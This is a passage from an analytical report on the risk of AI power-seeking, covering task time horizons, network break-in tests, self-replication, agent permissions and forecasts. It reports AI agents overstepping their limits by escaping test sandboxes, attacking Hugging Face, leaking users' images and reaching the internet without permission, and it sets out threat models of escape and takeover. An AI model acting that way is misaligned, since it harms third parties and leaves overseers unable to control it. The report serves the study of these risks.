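For power-seeking, other points on the curve can matter more. A hypothetical agent with h = 40 hours and k = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80 per cent on ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. If one failure would get the agent replaced, the 24-minute figure is more relevant. If it could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, even 360-hour tasks would matter. Its chance of success on each is 10 per cent, so ten independent attempts would give it a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

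However, real attempts are not independent. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with that last group.

The time horizon has grown very quickly:

| When | Model | 50% time horizon |
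|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | about 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The figures up to Opus 4.6 are from *Automating AI Research* (2026), in the newsletter Import AI. The last is from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which is somewhat less than fourfold growth per year.

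### How far can the time horizon be trusted?

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of these were guesses, and the best models could already do nearly everything in the test. METR (2026) had enlarged the set in January, but only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that those tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it needed the longer tasks in the November update.

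*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour estimate could become anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time is less affected because getting every task's length wrong by the same factor makes every model's horizon wrong by that factor too, which leaves the relative growth between models unchanged.

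The measured trend would understate the pace of progress if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and because only recent models can do them, METR would underestimate the time horizons of recent models. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

The larger problem is that the tasks are unrealistic, which is the first criticism in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks are mainly technical and self-contained, and a computer can score the results. People usually work with others on less clearly defined problems, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The human times also come from people new to the task, so a "two-hour" task might take an experienced team member much less time.

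The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee, even though those two models lead the group's index of capabilities.

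A plan to gain power over humans would involve a lot of judgement, such as guessing whom to trust or what a security team will notice. It would also face opposition, which METR's tasks don't include. A model with a week-long time horizon therefore might not be able to carry out a week-long plan against people who wanted to stop it. But models are now very good at the parts of such a plan that are well-defined technical problems.

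### Getting into a protected network

An AI's ability to break into other people's computers matters for shutdown because a copy running there would survive if the developers switched off the original. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

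AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no weakness planted for a model to find. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

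| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

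The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do in cybersecurity, so the result probably overstates what a member of the public could do with the released version. Those safeguards are less reassuring about a model inside its developer's own test systems, where versions without them exist.

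For this report, the test's biggest limitation is that it had no defenders trying to catch the agent. Whether it makes sense for an agent to act against its developers depends on its chance of success and on what happens if it is caught. The test also had few runs, so a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 12 about 5 per cent of the time.

Even so, the change since April is very large, though it may not have required an equally large change in skill. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model that finished all of them 3 times in 10 would be succeeding at about 96 per cent of steps, and one that succeeded at 99 per cent of steps would finish 72 per cent of the time. The steps surely aren't equally hard, but small gains in reliability at each step may help explain why the ability to carry out long sequences can seem to arrive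 suddenly.

Tests on real software and hardware gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges labelled easy, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. Because the researchers asked the models to break in, these results measure only ability, not how often a model would try to break in uninvited.

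### Could a model keep itself running elsewhere?

Researchers use the term "rogue replication" for an AI system copying itself to computers outside its developers' control and keeping itself running there. The system would have to copy its files out of the developers' systems, find suitable computers, and pay for them or take them without permission.

In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this risk and for the risk that it would automate AI research. METR had earlier judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in either way, and it considered the new model a low-risk improvement of that kind. The model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's is roughly fifteen times as long, so METR's judgement doesn't automatically apply to it.

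Zero Energy provides some evidence about getting into computers, but not about the other parts of replication. A leading model needs a cluster of specialised chips to run, which an ordinary office network wouldn't have. A system that found such chips would also have to use them, perhaps for months, without the owner noticing the electricity bill or the missing capacity. SysAdmin and Instrumental Choices, two of the benchmarks in the previous section, gave models chances to take extra access or another team's cloud credits, but neither required them to keep themselves running on what they took.

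Anyone can download an open-weight model and run copies on suitable hardware. The original developer can't switch those copies off, so the model can be outside its developer's control without escaping. AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cybersecurity, and later found a smaller gap. That comparison didn't settle whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in capability, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

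### Improving AI

An agent that could design better AI systems might soon overcome its present limits. Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggest that agents can't do this yet. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and six days to work on it, then asked the paper's authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results.

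According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. AI can speed up research that much without being able to direct it. Suppose a research team spends 60 per cent of its time programming and running experiments, and AI makes that part six times as fast. Work that used to take 10 days then takes 5, with 4 days of human judgement and 1 day of programming and experiments. Even if AI made that last day's work instantaneous, the total would only fall to 4 days, because people would still have to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

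Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Google also has two capability thresholds for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. The forecaster FutureSearch reports that Google lists both as not reached by Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that tried to make itself more capable today would still depend on people for some of the most important decisions. It could have more influence over the details, because it writes many of them.

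### What people allow agents to do

There is much less public evidence about what AI agents are permitted to do than about how skilled they are. Permissions matter because they can give the same model different opportunities. If a coding agent can only propose a change, a person has to accept it, but an agent that can run commands can make the change itself. If it also has a payment account, it can rent more computers, which it would otherwise have to obtain by deception or theft.

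AI developers have gone furthest in giving such permissions. Import AI describes how they have AI systems write code and, increasingly, the tests for that code, and check it as well. This saves a lot of work, but it also lets the systems help decide whether their own work is acceptable. Epoch AI's finding that no model met its employee standard gives firms a reason to keep a person responsible for the results. They may still delegate, since software that falls short of a good employee can be fast and cheap enough to use.

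The number of agents also matters, because rare behaviour will occur regularly if enough agents are running. If an agent oversteps its permissions once in 10,000 tasks and a company runs 100,000 tasks a day, the company should expect about ten cases a day. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many agents firms use or what those agents may do without approval. But OpenAI's 2026 incidents give some idea of the scale at one developer, where thousands of agents were running in a single set of tests.

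### The incidents at OpenAI

Companies test unreleased models in "sandboxes", computing environments cut off from other networks. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped one, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced tighter security in August. It also acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents had acted on the internet without authorisation. Some affected US and Australian government websites, and in others the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

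The new security soon failed. On 20 September, an agent being tested on an information search found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The research firm Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this.

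A chatbot is useful to an agent that has to find something out, so the September case looks like the shortcuts in Instrumental Choices, where models broke a rule because doing so helped with the task, though this is a guess about the agent's reasons. In Kahn's account, the agent gained only a limited kind of access, and nothing suggests that it tried to avoid being switched off. The July attack was far more serious. It happened because agents had both the skill to escape and the tendency to use that skill, at least under the conditions of those tests.

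OpenAI has since changed how it trains its models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing it. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to become a "safety case", the kind of structured argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In October it announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

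OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a halt, the models' output stops within 35 seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in took five hours, so the weak point is likely to be noticing that something is wrong. In July, hundreds of agents were already attacking another company by the time OpenAI found out.

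### Does the 2022 explanation still hold?

Turner and Tadepalli thought the agents of 2022 were harmless because they could not learn the complex action sequences needed to resist their designers. This is out of date as a general claim about long action sequences. Current models finish technical tasks that take a person a week, and two of them have broken into a network that security experts spent months protecting.

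Their narrower point, about resisting the designers, still partly holds. OpenAI was able to shut down its agents once it knew what they were doing. No test described here required a model to keep running for long while capable people tried to stop it, and models are still poor at the kind of judgement this would require. They also depend on large amounts of specialised hardware that other people own and can disconnect. On this evidence, a model that tried to defy a determined government would very probably fail.

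Some agents can now carry out smaller acts of defiance. The agents of 2022 could not escape a sandbox against the developer's wishes, but OpenAI's agents did so in July and again in September. When a current model stays within the limits set for it, it is often capable of breaking them. It may be following its instructions, as nearly all the models in the shutdown tests did when they could verify the order, or it may expect no benefit from breaking the limits. Either reason could change with a different task or round of training, even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

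## What do forecasts say about timing, and how far can they be trusted?

Most published AI forecasts are about capabilities, usually when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though forecasters define it differently. We can infer little about dangerous power-seeking from an AGI date alone, because a system would also need a disposition to seek power and an opportunity to do so. Trouble can also come before AGI, since the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July fell short of it by most definitions.

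To get from one forecast to the other, someone has to multiply:

$$P(\text{harm by }T)=P(\text{capable by }T)\times P(\text{disposed}\mid\text{capable})\times P(\text{opportunity}\mid\text{capable, disposed})$$

The vertical bar means "given". A forecaster who is certain that capable systems will exist by 2030, but gives 10 per cent to each of the other two factors, arrives at 1 per cent. Some analysts divide the factors further. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use as a separate one.

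### Six premises up to 2070

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a probability for each step of an argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because many readers should live to see it. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

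| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
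| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise 40 per cent because he expected a completely safe system to be very hard to build, but thought developers might get a long way by training against any power-seeking they could observe, and that tests would catch many failures before release. The fourth premise requires people to respond inadequately to earlier, smaller incidents. OpenAI's escapes in 2026 look like the warnings Carlsmith had in mind, and the September escape came after the company had already tightened its security once. On the fifth premise, Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, very far from the loss of all human control.

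More than five years later, 65 per cent looks too low for the first premise. Models now prove research-level mathematics and break into hardened networks, although their judgement is poor enough that one could dispute whether they qualify. But raising the first premise to 100 per cent and leaving the others alone would increase the total only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. Certainty about the third premise alone would raise it to 12.8 per cent.

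In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total. Shorter timelines alone could not explain the increase if the other five figures stayed the same, because even certainty about the first premise would leave the total below 10 per cent.

Carlsmith calls the numbers "unstable", with good reason. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and the central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood. Adding premises also tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 90 per cent each give a total of only 53 per cent. To check for this, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, but admits that familiarity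 with the first set of numbers makes this a weak test. Multiplying the six probabilities also gives only a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

Thorstad cites a related 2024 argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who reaches the much stronger conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung's five premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it, that some of it will have goals its designers did not intend, that some of those systems will try to disempower humanity, and that they will succeed. Dung leaves readers to supply the probabilities. If the fifth premise is certain, the conclusion has a probability of 41 per cent when each of the first four is given 80 per cent, and 6 per cent when each is given 50 per cent.

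The fifth premise can be treated as certain because Dung calls a system capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. This definition makes the first premise harder to establish, since a system that could break into most networks but still lose to a determined government wouldn't count.

Like Carlsmith, Dung bases the third premise mainly on how hard it is to give advanced AI the intended goals. Dung adds that many companies and states may eventually be able to build such systems, and that one failure among them is enough. However, the strict meaning of "capable" weakens this point too, because a rogue system surrounded by strong rivals might not be able to win. Dung replies to the hope that well-behaved systems would stop the others by saying that it requires several optimistic assumptions, including that the first developer to build such a system is responsible.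 The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, so doubts about whether that idea applies to trained systems also affect Dung's conclusion.

### Extrapolating from trends

Neither Carlsmith nor Dung predicts which year capable systems will arrive. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made the most prominent attempt in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year and median can be years apart. Someone might give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think there is an even chance that nothing of the kind happens before 2031.

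Since then they have published regular updates. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder would need to complete one-year tasks with 80 per cent success, rather than three-year tasks.

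In a simple calculation, such choices move the date by about two years. The 80 per cent time horizon was about 1.5 hours in April. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over ten doublings, which at 4 months each would last until late 2029. Under the earlier assumptions, a target of three working years and a doubling time of 5.5 months, it would take until late 2031. Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 is earlier than both, so it requires the doublings to speed up.

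In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that people disagree strongly about that speed-up, and that no time horizon clearly corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much faster AI makes a company's engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain once makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast.

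Their November forecast is for much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

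METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration was due to AI, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent.

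They support the new forecast with several methods, whose results run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods aren't independent, because several use METR's estimate as an input, so a great deal depends on one uncertain measurement at one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Raising those figures to the power 0.8, the same sort of calculation that turns 2 into about 1.7, would put AI's contribution at only 1.2 times at the low end and 2.4 times at the high end.

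### A sudden fall in prediction error

A second trend comes from OpenAI's own records. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between at each step. Its logarithm, the pretraining loss, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

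where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. Lower is better.

Two days later, in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

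This could be the start of a lasting acceleration, or OpenAI could be catching up after a delay. gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, favours the second explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. A company can only catch up on the same delay once, so on this view the steep line is a poor guide to long-term progress. The next few models should help show which explanation is right.

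Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says more generally that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss therefore leaves out the stage of training in which researchers have looked for signs of reward-seeking.

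Broader measures of capability don't show a matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in finished models in three of four measures by April. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

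### Surveys and individual forecasters

Experts as a group expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave such agreement an 80 per cent chance before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other kinds of question, was 2047.

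The 2050 date is a median that assumes the event happens, and the panel put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Its figures therefore imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 (half of 80) and 60 per cent by 2065, with an even chance reached in the late 2050s. These are approximate, since the median answers to two questions don't combine exactly.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2050 and 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at one job. But Lifland and colleagues also give about even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and that milestone seems at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, so the two groups plainly disagree. The survey predates METR's report on Anthropic and most of this year's results in mathematics, so some experts may have changed their minds since May.

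Several prominent people have recently given early dates. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027. Digg reported a forecast by Shane Legg, and the Free Press Journal reported one by Demis Hassabis, both co-founders of Google DeepMind. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later, he published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast.

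| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
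| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Legg's figure and Erdil's 20 per cent are compatible, because a system could match ordinary people without being better than every expert. Hassabis sets a higher bar than Legg and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but has since changed that forecast, citing the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. That progress is good evidence about problems whose answers a computer can check, but weaker evidence about jobs that require judgement, where METR and Epoch AI still found models lacking.

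None of the events in the table is an attempt to gain power. Legg could be right about Minimal AGI in 2027 without any system ever resisting its developers.

### How quickly will people give AI access?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Organisations will also need time to adapt to AI, and adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so one that pursued its instructions in absurd ways would fail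 long before it was given control of anything important.

The evidence since then is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, months before superforecasters expected them to reach $90 billion. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

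Their argument is strongest against scenarios in which a system needs control of hospitals, banks or armies. It is weaker when the risk comes from the developers' own use of AI. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company from inside a test, before any customer had adopted them. Trials in minor roles also wouldn't expose a system that had reason to wait for a better chance of success.

### How accurate have past forecasts been?

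For the last two years, most mistaken forecasts of AI's abilities have underestimated them. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better in 2025, when they estimated the chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most confident quarter put the chance at 81 per cent and the least confident quarter at 30 per cent.

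Forecasters have also at times predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of its pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. At those speeds, a year of the scenario takes between 16 and 18 months. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people whose predictions for 2025 were quite close overall. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

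| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 97% in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon (most of the expert panel) | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (survey of 421) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks (survey of 421) | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
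| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (survey of 421) | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem (survey of 421) | 2% by the end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts were often too slow because Todd placed them halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

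Corrections to forecasts can be unstable, which is a reason not to simply move every date forward. AI 2027 presented a scenario set in 2027. By the start of 2026, its team had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming to late 2029, and they now expect something more advanced than automated programming in 2027. Someone who followed these forecasts closely would have changed their plans twice in under two years.

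Good short-term predictions also don't show who is right about the long term. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. A likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean, as Lifland and Erdil do.

Forecasts of power-seeking itself have almost no track record. The closest question in the survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy", which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown, from low to medium in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 65 per cent chance, and it happened. But that rating is also about what models can do. Forecasters haven't yet shown that they can predict how often models will try to seek power, and we can't infer from the surprises in mathematics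 whether those forecasts would be too high or too low.

### An illustration with invented numbers

We can make a rough estimate of the chance that an AI system makes a serious attempt to gain power over humans that people cannot quickly reverse. As a starting point, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that capable enough systems exist by the end of 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040, which loosely follows Erdil. Suppose also that, if such systems exist, there is a 20 per cent chance that one of them is disposed to make the attempt, and that, if one is, there is a 30 per cent chance that it gets the opportunity. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1.2 per cent chance of an attempt by the end of 2028 and a 3 per cent chance by 2040.

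We can now vary one input at a time. For capability by 2040, 20 per cent is roughly the expert panel's estimate, and 95 per cent is roughly what someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues would say. The range for disposition is wide because an informed reader could side with either Thorstad or Yudkowsky.

| Input varied | Range | Result by end of 2028 | Result by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2–80% for 2028, 20–95% for 2040 | 0.1–4.8% | 1.2–5.7% |
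| Disposition | 2–60% | 0.1–3.6% | 0.3–9% |
| Opportunity | 10–60% | 0.4–2.4% | 1–6% |

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the most important input is the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. For 2028 this is the capability timeline, where the high figure is 40 times the low one. By 2040 the optimists' and sceptics' figures for capability differ by a factor of less than 5, while the high and low figures for disposition still differ by a factor of 30. On these numbers, better timelines would help most with decisions about the next two years. For later decisions, it would be more useful to find out what training does to a system's goals.

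The calculation treats the factors as independent, but they may not be. If capability arrives quickly, developers have less time to find flaws or secure their computers. Suppose fast and slow arrival are equally likely. Disposition is 30 per cent if arrival is fast and 10 per cent if it is slow, and opportunity is 40 per cent if arrival is fast and 20 per cent if it is slow. The averages are the same as before, but the result for 2040 rises from 3 to 3.5 per cent because disposition and opportunity now tend to occur together. Thorstad expects a link that would lower the total, because systems that learn from a broader range of situations would be less likely to pursue the wrong goal in a new one. The most capable systems would then also be the least likely to try to gain power.

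## Why do some authors decline to give a date, and what do they offer instead?

Many of the best-known works on AI power-seeking give no date for it, and their authors have different reasons. Turner and colleagues were limiting the scope of a mathematical paper. Bostrom and Russell made arguments about what would follow if someone built a superintelligent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the outcome is much easier to predict than the date. An objection to one reason may not apply to the others.

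### Three reasons for leaving out the date

Turner and colleagues say they make no claims about timing and instead study the consequences of optimal action in MDPs. They expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. Their proofs would be equally valid whether such systems arrived in 2027 or 2200, so any date would have had to come from other evidence. The omission is a problem only when someone cites the paper to show that the danger is close.

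Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about practical risk, but he writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough is near or that anyone can predict its date precisely. He argues that if people build a machine far more capable than themselves, with goals they would not endorse, its reasons to acquire resources and protect itself will make it dangerous. A conditional argument like this can be sound even if nobody ever builds the machine. Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) is similarly conditional, asking what happens if AI researchers succeed in what they are trying to do.

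Russell also had a historical reason to be cautious about dates. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the people closest to an invention can be badly wrong about it a few years beforehand, so the feeling that AGI is decades away is very weak evidence that it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi gave a chain reaction in uranium about a 10 per cent chance in 1939, then ran the first reactor in 1942.

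The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, so people waiting for an agreed signal would wait until it was too late.

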